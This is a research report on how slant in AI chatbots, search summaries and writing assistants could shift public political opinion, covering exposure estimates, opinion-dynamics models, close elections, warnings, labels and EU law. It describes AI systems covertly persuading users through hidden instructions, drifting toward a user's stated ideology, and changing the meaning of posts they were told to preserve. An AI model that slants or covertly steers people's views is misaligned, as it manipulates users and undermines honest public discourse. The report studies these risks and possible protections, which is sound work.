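Search reaches far more people than chatbots do. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* reports that 655 million people worldwide visit generative AI sites each month. That figure covers visits to websites, so it probably misses many people who use only an app. Search Engine Journal, also using Similarweb's data, reports that 3.3 billion people use search each month and that 95% of ChatGPT's users also use Google. Google reported in July 2025 that more than 2 billion people see its AI Overviews.

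The Center for Information Technology Policy cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Estimates of how many have used AI for information about elections are lower, ranging from 8% to 40% depending on the survey question.

Grokipedia has far fewer readers than Wikipedia. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, estimates that search engines bring it about 1.3 million page views a month, compared with 2.1 billion for Wikipedia. Wikipedia therefore gets about 1,615 times as many page views from search, but only 70 times as many citations from AI products. Relative to those page views, AI products cite Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia, and it may reach more people through ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode than through its own site. These figures are estimates from Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, and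 a citation doesn't show how much of an answer came from Grokipedia.

### How often the subject is political

Most of what people read from these products has nothing to do with politics. Anthropic reports that 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touch on politics, under a broad definition that includes people finding their way around government services. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analyses 250,000 conversations from a single week, puts the share specifically about elections or voting at only 0.51%.

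Conversations with AI turn to politics more often around elections. Free Systems, which defines politics more narrowly, found that the political share of conversations in eight states with May 2026 primaries rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on the day of the midterms, about 10% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The share about elections was roughly ten times the share in the earlier week.

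Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these, and Fisher and colleagues found large shifts in opinion on policies that most participants had never heard of. Requests for advice are rare overall, but they may be concentrated where a slanted answer would have the most influence.

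Someone who has ten conversations a week with a chatbot has about 520 a year. If Anthropic's percentages apply, about 30 of these touch on politics in the broad sense, and two or three are about elections.

The 770 people in the two main groups of Agarwal and Sen's experiment made 70,132 searches in two weeks, or about 91 each. If 42% of searches trigger an AI overview, a person searching that often would see about 1,000 overviews a year. About 2% of the overviews that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected were on politics, and another 4% were on law and government. At those rates, the person would see about 20 a year on politics, or about 60 including law and government.

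By this estimate, regular chatbot users and regular search users encounter AI text about politics roughly equally often, but search has about five times as many users. The search estimate is less reliable because it relies on trending searches, which are a poor guide to what people usually look up. Both figures are averages, and a minority of people who follow politics closely probably account for much of the total exposure.

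Exposure to slant on any one issue would be much rarer. In the stealth experiment, the chatbot raised basic income about twice per person in eight weeks. Twenty to sixty political overviews a year is about three to nine in eight weeks, but they would cover many subjects, and some would have no slant.

### Text that appears without a request

AI Overviews appear to anyone who searches, including people who would never choose to use a chatbot, whereas ChatGPT responds to people who ask it something and the explanations on X appear only when someone presses a button. Some people who search may not realise they are reading AI text. When Agarwal and Sen asked participants after their study whether their search pages had changed, more than 95% had noticed no change or were unsure, even in the group whose overviews had disappeared for two weeks.

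When someone tags Grok under a post on X, it replies in public, so everyone else who reads the thread can see the answer too. Many of the people who saw Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025 had not asked it anything.

How much political text people see from chatbots depends largely on what they ask, which is why it rises around elections. For Google's AI overviews, it also depends on when Google decides to show one. If Google showed overviews as often for political searches as it does for science searches, about five times as many political searches would produce one, even if nobody changed what they searched for.

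## How small individual shifts could add up across a population

A shift in opinion that makes no practical difference to one person can affect an electorate if millions of people shift in the same direction.

### Shared errors

Suppose 10,000 people each estimate some quantity, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, high and low guesses mostly cancel. The typical error of the average is then 1 ÷ √10,000, or 0.01.

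Suppose a slanted text has also moved each of them by 0.034 standard deviations, the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. Averaging does not reduce this shift, because everyone's opinion has moved the same way. The shift is more than three times as large as the remaining random error. With a million people, the random error would fall to 0.001, but the shared shift would still be 0.034.

The influence can add up across a population even if it is stronger on some questions than on others. If 1% of the variance in people's errors comes from a source they all share, the average of 10,000 people's answers is only about as accurate as the average of 100 independent answers. Shared errors affect public knowledge as well as votes. Hearing a claim from five friends is normally better evidence than hearing it from one, but not if all five read it in the same search summary.

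A shift in opinion can be called an error only where there is a correct answer. On basic income or abortion, pushing many people in the same direction changes the balance of opinion, whether or not anyone was mistaken. If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations moves about 1.4% of people from one side to the other.

The number in that calculation comes from an experiment in which the stealth chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed opponents of basic income one way and supporters the other. Used on a whole country, it would bring the two sides slightly closer together and hardly move the average. A company that wanted to move the average would have to push everyone the same way, and people who already agreed might not move. If only opponents moved, by the 0.057 standard deviations that Velez and colleagues estimated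 for them, the average opinion of an evenly divided public would shift by about 0.03 standard deviations.

People's errors were already correlated before AI, since millions watched the same television channels. AI could add a slant shared by people who otherwise get their information from different places. Switching to another company's product may not remove this slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases across model families, possibly because the models were trained on much of the same internet text.

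However, the same model can lean differently for different users. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zürich and University College London, found that the wording of a question affects a model's political stance, and that models shift towards the ideology a user states. ChatGPT's memory had a similar but very small effect. In an evenly divided country, slants that follow the user largely cancel out, so only a slant that is the same for everyone can change which side is ahead.

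### Opinions that pass through an AI

People also influence one another, and an AI model that edits their posts can alter each exchange. To study this, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a mathematical model of opinion change that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

An opinion in this model is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Everyone has a starting opinion. In each round, people mix that starting opinion with the opinions their neighbours on the network seem to hold:

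new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' opinions after AI editing

The weight λ is a person's *stubbornness*. Someone with a stubbornness of 1 would never change their opinion, and someone with a stubbornness of 0 would adopt the average of what their neighbours appear to think. The average can give some neighbours more weight than others.

In the simplest version, the AI edits every opinion like this:

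edited opinion = m × original opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν is the AI's *neutral point*, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. The AI's *pull*, 1 − m, is the fraction of the distance to the neutral point that each edit moves an opinion. If m is 0.8 and the neutral point is 0.7, each edit moves an opinion a fifth of the way to 0.7, so 0.5 becomes 0.54 and 0.9 becomes 0.86.

If the average starting opinion is 0.5, one round of editing makes the average post 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04 more favourable than its writer. This is the *one-off bias*, roughly what an audit of edited posts measures. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the average opinion eventually shifts by

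(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × one-off bias

With a stubbornness of 0.3, the factor is 0.7 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.59, so the one-off bias of 0.04 becomes a lasting shift of about 0.064.

In the first round, people read posts that average 0.54 and give them 70% of the weight, so the average opinion rises from 0.5 to 0.528. This rise of 0.028 is smaller than the one-off bias of 0.04. In the next round, people write from their new opinions, the AI edits those posts too, and the average reaches 0.544, then 0.552 a round later. Each increase is 56% of the one before, and over many rounds they add up to 0.064.

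Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes. In the example, each new opinion is 30% starting opinion, 56% neighbours' real opinions and 14% the AI's neutral point. The neighbours' opinions also mix starting opinions with the AI's neutral point, so once opinions settle, the neutral point accounts for 14 ÷ (14 + 30), or about 32%, of the average opinion.

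In this example, the network amplifies the bias only if stubbornness is below about 0.44. At 0.6, the lasting shift would be about 0.024, little more than half the one-off bias. The AI also cannot pull the average past its own neutral point.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and that each person exerts as much influence in total as they receive. Under these conditions, the average opinion would not change without the AI, however much people talked. If a chatbot moved everyone's starting opinion by 0.034 and then left their conversations alone, the average shift would therefore stay at 0.034. The amplification comes from an AI that intervenes in every round, so it would be a mistake to apply the factor to the results of the stealth experiment.

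### What drives the largest amplification

Real networks do not meet those conditions, since some people have far more followers than others. In the formula, the AI tones down opinions beyond its neutral point, but actual models often made favourable posts even more favourable.

Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on part of the Twitter network, with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower connections. They estimated the AI's effect from posts that Gemma 3 12B had actually edited. In one set of simulations about abortion, 40% of users started out leaning in favour. Without AI, the average opinion stayed against abortion. The average became more favourable as more users had Gemma edit their posts.

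The researchers then varied stubbornness and the starting split of opinion, with 60% of users relying on Gemma. The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the one-off bias. In absolute terms, the shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

The extreme factor of 8.9 is mainly due to low stubbornness. In the simple formula, the factor cannot exceed (1 − λ) ÷ λ, which is 2.3 at a stubbornness (λ) of 0.3. Reaching 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1, meaning that people give 90% of the weight to what others seem to think. Few people are likely to be that easily swayed about abortion. This limit need not hold exactly in the simulations, but they also produced larger shifts when users were less stubborn.

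The size of the lasting shift depends just as much on how widely the AI is used. In the simulation, the AI edits everything its users post. If it edited only 5% of posts in the worked example, the lasting shift would fall from 0.064 to about 0.005. LinkedIn has since withdrawn the post-improvement feature that was the paper's main example, so heavy use of this kind of editing is less likely there.

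The simulation also leaves out news, elections and everything else outside the network, and its users take every post at face value. Real readers may discount a post that sounds machine-polished, or may already know what the writer thinks.

Relaxing the assumptions does not always weaken the effect. In one variant, people used the AI less as their opinions became stronger, and the average opinion moved further in the AI's direction. One possible reason is that undecided people kept using the AI while those who most strongly disagreed with it wrote for themselves. In the same variant, letting people become less stubborn when their neighbours disagreed with them reduced the shift, though the simple formula would suggest the opposite.

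Tsirtsis and colleagues note that experiments with people support the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but nobody has tested the version in which an AI edits what people write on a real platform. The simulations show that a modest editing bias could grow if people use the AI enough and are easily enough influenced, but they do not estimate how much it has grown anywhere.

### Repeated exposure to a biased AI

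*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides laboratory evidence from non-political tasks that bias can build up. In the main task, people saw a group of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad.

An initial 50 people answered "sad" 53% of the time. Researchers trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it produced "sad" 65% of the time. Noise in the training data caused the exaggeration. The network reproduced a tilt of three percentage points toward "sad" when they trained it on correct answers with that tilt, but it output "sad" every time when they trained it on random answers with the same tilt.

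A new group then worked with the biased network. For each set of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the initial answers, which people gave before seeing the network's. These showed that people had learned the bias and were applying it to new faces. The share of "sad" answers rose from 49.9% before people worked with the network to 50.7% in the first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the last.

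When people worked with human partners, their own first answers did not become measurably more biased. They changed their answer in 11% of cases when a human disagreed with them, compared with 33% when the AI did. The difference arose partly because the human partners were less biased and partly because of what people were told about their partner. When the researchers told people that the AI was human, "sad" answers rose only to 55%.

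In another task, people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points made people's own estimates drift upwards by only about two points. The participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though both had influenced them equally. In a third experiment, people chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They became more biased after seeing pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, in which 85% of financial managers were white men.

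The stealth experiment found no such growth, but its participants encountered the topic only about twice on average, while Glickman and Sharot's participants saw the AI's answer 300 times. People who use a tool all day, such as a writing assistant, could come closer to 300 exposures.

Still, a judgement about twelve faces seen for half a second is easier to change than a political opinion, which people have reasons for, share with friends and hear a party defend. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people can absorb a bias without noticing than that years of slanted answers would change how they vote.

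The finding about noise could matter more for public opinion because it suggests how a slight lean in human writing could become a strong lean in a model. But the image network always gave its single best answer, whereas a language model usually picks among several plausible continuations, so it may not exaggerate a lean as much.

### Close elections

Mor Naaman, who worked on the 2023 and 2026 experiments with biased writing assistants, argues that small effects matter because so many people use the same models. Naaman told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to flip an election.

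Donald Trump won Pennsylvania in 2016 by about 44,000 votes out of roughly six million. If about 22,000 of his voters, less than 0.4% of all voters in the state, had switched to Hillary Clinton, she would have won it. On the yes-or-no question about basic income, the estimated effect of stealth persuasion was one percentage point. Taken at face value, that estimate means a company could have tipped Pennsylvania if a little over a third of the state's voters had used its chatbot.

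This calculation probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because the one-point effect could be due to chance and voters know much more about presidential candidates than about basic income.

In the 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues, Joe Biden's lead grew by 3.9 points after participants had five exchanges with a model that leaned towards him, equivalent to about 2% of voters changing sides. At that rate, overturning Donald Trump's 2016 margin in Pennsylvania would have required about 1.1 million of the state's voters, nearly one in five, to have such a conversation shortly before voting, all with models that leaned the same way. Enough Americans may use AI for election information, but ordinary conversations about elections seldom resemble those in the experiment, where the researchers instructed the models to give their own views.

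Velez and colleagues emphasise that chatbots rarely have an opportunity to influence voters. Only about 0.7% of conversations on their platform concerned the 2026 midterms, although the experiment ran until the end of September. They add that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. Yet they write that effects of the size they found "could matter in a close election". The two sides largely agree about the size of the effect but disagree about how worried to be.

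Almost any influence, including the weather, can decide a close enough election. Someone trying to exploit this would have to know in advance where the election would be close, or push everywhere. Velez and colleagues point out that steering people generally left or right would change a model's answers on many topics, which would give outside auditors more chances to detect it. Latent bias requires no planning or intent, because a lean shared by the major models would push in the same direction in every close election.

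In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon points out that getting people's attention is difficult and changing a settled view is harder still. Simon writes that a scenario in which AI persuasion skews election results "isn't even close", and worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions. The available numbers support this view for large swings, but they give less reason to rule out a shift of half a percentage point, which may be enough to change the result in a state like Pennsylvania.

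Tadepalli concludes that the strong persuasion seen in experiments has not carried over to the real world, since there is no evidence of it there. That lack of evidence is a reason to doubt a swing of ten points, which would be hard to miss, but not a shift as small as the stealth effect, which was barely detectable even in a large randomised experiment. Election results could not reveal a shift of that size if it affected the whole country, because there would be no unexposed voters for comparison.

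Greater persuasive skill would not necessarily change this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found signs that AI's advantage over champion debaters comes from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Polished posts and brief asides leave little room for that advantage.

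Competing sources also limit AI's influence, but they are not guaranteed. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez expect AI mostly to reinforce existing habits. They see one of the greater dangers in governments that control AI development and build their preferred narratives into it. If such a government also restricts other media, people's errors become more alike, and the closed world of the simulations describes real life better.

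### Whether a shared pull could improve public opinion

The mathematics applies whether the AI's neutral point is right or wrong. If that point is closer to the truth than the average opinion is, the same process that can spread a bias will instead move people's opinions toward the truth.

Some evidence supports this hope. In the task with moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm reduced their own average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. AI browsers also removed slant from news articles more often than they added it.

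But the conspiracy trials, like the experiments on overt persuasion, measured the effects of focused conversations. If the rarity of such conversations makes mass manipulation less likely, it also makes widespread benefits less likely. Search summaries are more likely to have either effect on a large scale, because people see them without seeking a conversation.

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford asks what it means if models persuade best with facts and evidence. Stafford doubts that facts will lose all their value, although something like the arms race a pessimist would expect, in which each side picks the facts that suit it and invents the rest, already happens by Stafford's own account.

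The earlier research on 19 models partly supports the pessimistic view. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), a university summary of that work, the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. People apparently respond to what looks like evidence, and readers who don't check it can't tell whether it is accurate.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) found no evidence that 4,088 conversations with language models narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, although about 44% of participants said that talking to the model had changed their views. The study compared these conversations with deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens receive balanced information, discuss an issue and then give their opinions again. Earlier polls of this kind had narrowed the partisan gap, and the researchers confirmed this in their data. The comparison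 was not part of the preregistered plan, and failing to find an effect does not prove there is none.

Evidence from a real platform is mixed too. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compared political discussion on Reddit before and after the release of ChatGPT. Users' political positions moved further apart, while their hostility declined. Centrist and neutral users moved slightly to the left. This looks like the kind of population-wide change the mathematical model describes, but ChatGPT came out three weeks after the 2022 US midterms, when political discussion would probably have changed anyway. The study also measured what people posted. If some had begun to polish their comments with ChatGPT, the comments could have become more partisan and more polite without any change in their writers' beliefs.

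## Whether warnings, labels and legal rules protect readers

People who don't notice a slant can't correct for it, so the obvious protection is to warn them. Two research teams tested such warnings and reported opposite results in 2026.

In the second experiment of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and told others about it immediately afterwards. In both groups, opinions still moved towards the assistant's side about as far as they did without a warning.

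Reed Orchinik and David Rand had more success in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which tested overt persuasion. Participants answered questions about their opinion on a political topic. Some then read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Everyone then had at least three exchanges with a model trying to change their opinion, and answered the same questions again.

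In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The outcome measure combined four opinion questions with a choice of which of two charities should receive $100. The warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A longer version, which also disclosed the side the model would argue for, reduced it by 3.5 points, which was just significant.

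Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the shift by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. This estimate is less certain than the interval suggests, because it depends heavily on the method. When they pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, and the average shift without a warning was 8.4 points. Dividing the two gives a reduction of only about a quarter, although that figure isn't right either, because the two averages weight the topics differently.

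### Why one warning worked and the other did not

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. If Williams-Ceci and colleagues divided their 1,097 participants equally among a control group, an unwarned group, a warned group and a group told afterwards, each group would have had about 270 people. If the assistant moved opinions by 0.3 standard deviations and a warning halved that, a simple comparison between two groups of this size would probably miss the difference. However, the researchers had also measured opinions weeks earlier, which would have made the comparison more sensitive. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the warnings had not made "any dent" in the shift, but also, more cautiously, that they did not "reliably" reduce it.

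The content of the warnings may matter too. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had asked people to be careful because the AI was biased, but the magazine itself described a warning about possible misinformation. Someone on guard against misinformation looks for false statements and may find nothing wrong with a suggestion that is true but one-sided.

The evidence is mixed on whether a warning has to name the direction of the slant. Orchinik and Rand found no significant difference between their general warning and the version that disclosed the model's side, though their second experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that direction did matter. Its 2,144 US participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such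 as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and GPT-4.1 tried to talk them out of it in three exchanges.

Before the conversation, a quarter of participants read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". Another quarter read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A third group read the same claim, along with information about political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The rest read nothing.

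Among people who saw no notice, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among people who had read about the training data, and by 0.86 among those who had also read about Altman. These partisan warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, and both worked significantly better than the general notice.

Orchinik and Rand may have found different results because their general warning mentioned a motive. It said that someone can instruct a model to manipulate people, whereas the general notice described bias as a flaw that developers try to fix. People may discount an argument more when they suspect an agenda than when they expect an occasional error. If so, telling writers that an assistant is biased could fail because bias sounds like a technical fault. But the two experiments also differed in their topics, and nobody has compared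 the two wordings directly.

A warning also has to appear when people can use it. In a conversation, the reader sees an argument and can dispute it. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a model compare the transcripts and found that people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, rather than simply paying less attention. A writing assistant gives people no one to argue with, because it continues the writer's own sentence, and the writer has to decide within a second or two whether the suggestion fits. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared alongside the biased suggestions.

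Self-persuasion is another possible explanation. If people change their minds because of what they have written, telling them afterwards that the assistant was biased comes too late, because they may already regard the essay's arguments as their own. An earlier warning should still help if it makes people write more independently.

There is some evidence that showing people an AI's values can make them rely on it less. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts with an AI assistant on subjects such as their favourite food or holiday. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey. Seeing the chart reduced the AI's share of the text by an average of 20%.

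The chart may just have reminded people that the AI had a point of view. They had probably not spotted a slant and avoided it, because most of the assistant's suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart. Gao and colleagues did not measure opinions. Writing more independently may not be enough to protect people's opinions, since in the experiment on standardised testing, even people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions moved towards its side.

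The success of the chatbot warnings may also be partly a demand effect. Someone who has just read that an AI may try to manipulate them, and is then asked the same question again, may stick to their first answer to avoid looking gullible. That would reduce the measured shift whether or not the argument had persuaded them. This is less likely in the writing experiment, where weeks passed between the two surveys. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same warning before they use either a chatbot or a writing assistant, then ask about their opinions again some weeks later.

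### What a warning costs

A warning can make people resist good information as well as bad. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, the model defended the consensus among economists and was instructed not to invent evidence, so the people who resisted it were mostly keeping mistaken beliefs. Among participants who had agreed strongly with a mistaken belief, 34% abandoned it after an ordinary conversation, compared with 22% of those who had read the strongest warning.

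The researchers also told Democrats that the model's training data leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left, using selected facts about the same model for both warnings. A politician could do the same to get people to ignore an accurate chatbot. This kind of resistance depends on what people believe about a model, which may have little to do with how slanted it is.

The partisan warning with the material about Altman lowered general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and willingness to have AI challenge one's opinions again by 0.20. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust from their warning, which named no party. They see this as a sign that the warning made people resist persuasion without turning them against AI in general. They did not test whether it also made people resist accurate corrections, and they note that warnings may work differently in conversations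 about facts.

In some tasks, a warning about errors may be enough. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which some people learned how often an AI system made mistakes, others how often it was right, and others neither. The warning about mistakes reduced how much of the AI's bias people took on. But an error rate makes sense for recommendations that are each right or wrong, not for a summary of a strike in which every sentence is true.

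### Labels that name the author

Many proposed rules would require labels on AI-written text instead of warnings about persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about its author.

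On average, the messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, but messages labelled as AI-written persuaded people as much as unlabelled ones. The estimate is uncertain enough that labels could have reduced persuasion slightly, probably by less than a fifth. The word "expert" in the label may have offset some distrust of AI, and the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors, so a plainer label on a less accurate text could have more effect.

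In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income on a page that looked like the BBC's website. Half of them saw a sentence at the end saying ChatGPT had generated the article. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It did not significantly change support for the policy.

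Some versions of the article presented only the benefits of basic income, while others covered both sides. The label reduced perceived accuracy by about the same amount in both cases, so it made readers slightly more sceptical but didn't help them tell which versions were slanted.

The label "Generated by AI" applies equally to balanced summaries and to those that lean left or right. To correct for a slant, a reader has to know its direction and roughly how strong it is, or what the text has left out. If a reader just trusts all AI text a little less, a slanted summary will still influence them in the same direction, but less strongly. A reader who wrongly assumes that every AI leans left may correct in the wrong direction.

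Readers learn even less from the label when people and models have written the text together. If a model fixes the commas in one post and turns another from a complaint into a slogan, both posts might carry the same label. Readers would want to know whether the model had changed the writer's position, but even the writer may not have noticed a change.

Besides disclosing that AI made something, a label can warn that it is manipulated or misleading. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments in which Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In the first, labeling an image as AI-generated reduced belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, while labeling it as manipulated reduced belief by 0.27. In the second, a label that disclosed AI generation and warned that the image could mislead people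 reduced belief by 0.34.

These stronger labels worked on images that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. Someone would have to make a similar judgement about each slanted text, and that judgement would be much harder to defend. A fact-checker can show that a photographed event never happened, but whether a summary of a strike includes too little about the disruption is partly a matter of opinion.

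### European law as it stands

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that neither of the European Union's two main laws on the subject, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, covers unintended slant. They wrongly describe the AI Act as not yet in force. As Wittenberg and colleagues note, it came into force in August 2024, and its provisions have taken effect in stages since then.

| Provision | Start date in the law as passed | Main obstacle to covering unintended slant |
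|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5: ban on manipulative techniques | February 2025 | Requires a distorted decision and significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 53: documentation of models | August 2025 | No clear duty to test how a model edits opinions |
| AI Act, Article 55: systemic risks | August 2025 | Covers only the most powerful models |
| AI Act, Article 50: disclosure | August 2026 | Reveals the use of AI, not the slant |
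| AI Act, Annex III: high-risk systems | August 2026 | Covers only systems intended to influence votes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34: systemic risks | August 2023 for the first large platforms | Covers only very large platforms and search engines |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. It also proposed giving providers of existing AI systems more time to add machine-readable marks to their output. Whenever they apply, neither set of rules would require anyone to reveal or remove an unintended slant.

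Tsirtsis and colleagues do not discuss Article 5, which at first seems the most relevant provision. It bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

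Unintended slant is unlikely to meet these conditions. A model that makes posts about feminism more favourable by default is hardly acting "purposefully", and its suggestions aren't subliminal, since the writer can read them. Even a deliberate campaign might escape the ban. The hidden instruction in the experiment by Velez and colleagues was purposeful and undisclosed, but it barely changed opinions, so a regulator would struggle to show that it had led anyone to a different decision, let alone a significantly harmful one.

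The disclosure rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have the weakness of any label that names only the author, and they have exceptions. A *deployer* (a person or organisation that uses an AI system) has to disclose that AI wrote a text only if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers, so the duty would not cover someone who uses a model to polish a private post about abortion.

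Companies that provide AI systems must also, under a separate duty, mark their output in a machine-readable way. Tools are exempt if they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the meaning of what the user wrote. A company would presumably claim this exemption for a button that improves posts. The audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues is a reason to dispute that claim, because models shifted the opinions in posts even when told to keep their meaning. But if the company lost the dispute, it would only have to mark the text as involving AI.

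### Systemic risks and small slants

Article 53 requires companies to document how they train and test general-purpose models. Tsirtsis and colleagues say it is unclear whether this includes testing for a tendency to nudge opinions. The Act comes closer to covering this than they suggest, because an annex asks for the methods used to detect identifiable biases in training data, where applicable. But a model can add slant when editing even if its developer has checked the data, and companies give the documents to regulators on request, not to readers.

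Article 55 goes further and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that biased editing would count as a systemic risk, because the examples in the Act concern illegal, false or discriminatory content. But those examples come from an explanatory recital, and the Act's definition of systemic risk is broader. It includes foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights or "society as a whole" that can spread at scale.

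The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, which it describes as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, particularly where people can't reasonably detect the influence. Hidden instructions to promote a policy would fit that description quite well, but latent bias fits it badly because a default lean that nobody planned is not strategic. The code is voluntary and is only one way for developers to show that they comply with the law.

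The Act's rules on systemic risk may also miss smaller models. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Gemma 3 12B, which slanted tweets on all six topics in the audit, was trained with roughly a tenth of that. The threshold makes sense for dangers that grow with a model's abilities, but a small, cheap model can slant millions of posts if a large platform uses it.

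The argument of Tsirtsis and colleagues seems weakest for the Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms instead of models. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks from the design of their services, including their algorithms. One of the listed risks is a negative effect on civic discourse or elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that biased outputs probably do not qualify as such a risk because they need not be false, and that nobody has yet shown that they cause harm. But Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, and for civic discourse it does not require false content or intent to harm.

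X's guideline on challenging mainstream narratives, which tilted Grok's explanations of posts about abortion, is the kind of design choice the article describes. The Commission already treated Grok as part of the platform when it opened an investigation in January 2026 into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service. It opened the investigation mainly because people had used Grok to make sexualised images.

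Even so, the duty to assess and reduce risks does not require neutrality. X could acknowledge the tilt, judge the risk to be small and change nothing, and a regulator would then have to explain how the tilt harms civic discourse. That is difficult without evidence that the explanations change readers' opinions, which the audit did not test. The law may help most indirectly, through Article 40, which gives approved researchers access to platform data that they could use to look for such an effect.

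Enforcement is also uncertain. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that large technology companies oppose these laws, and that platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to fund an independent body that would give researchers data. But the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The gap in legal protection is real but narrower than claimed. It is widest for writing assistants outside large platforms. A word processor that completes sentences is neither a social network nor a search engine, so Article 34 of the Digital Services Act does not cover it, and the AI Act would require little more than a mark on its output.

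Annex III of the AI Act covers systems "intended to be used" to influence elections or voting behaviour. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the Act could apply if researchers showed that biased editing changes how people vote. But evidence of an accidental effect would not be enough to bring a system under Annex III, because it would not show that the system was intended for that purpose.

### American rules and developers' own tests

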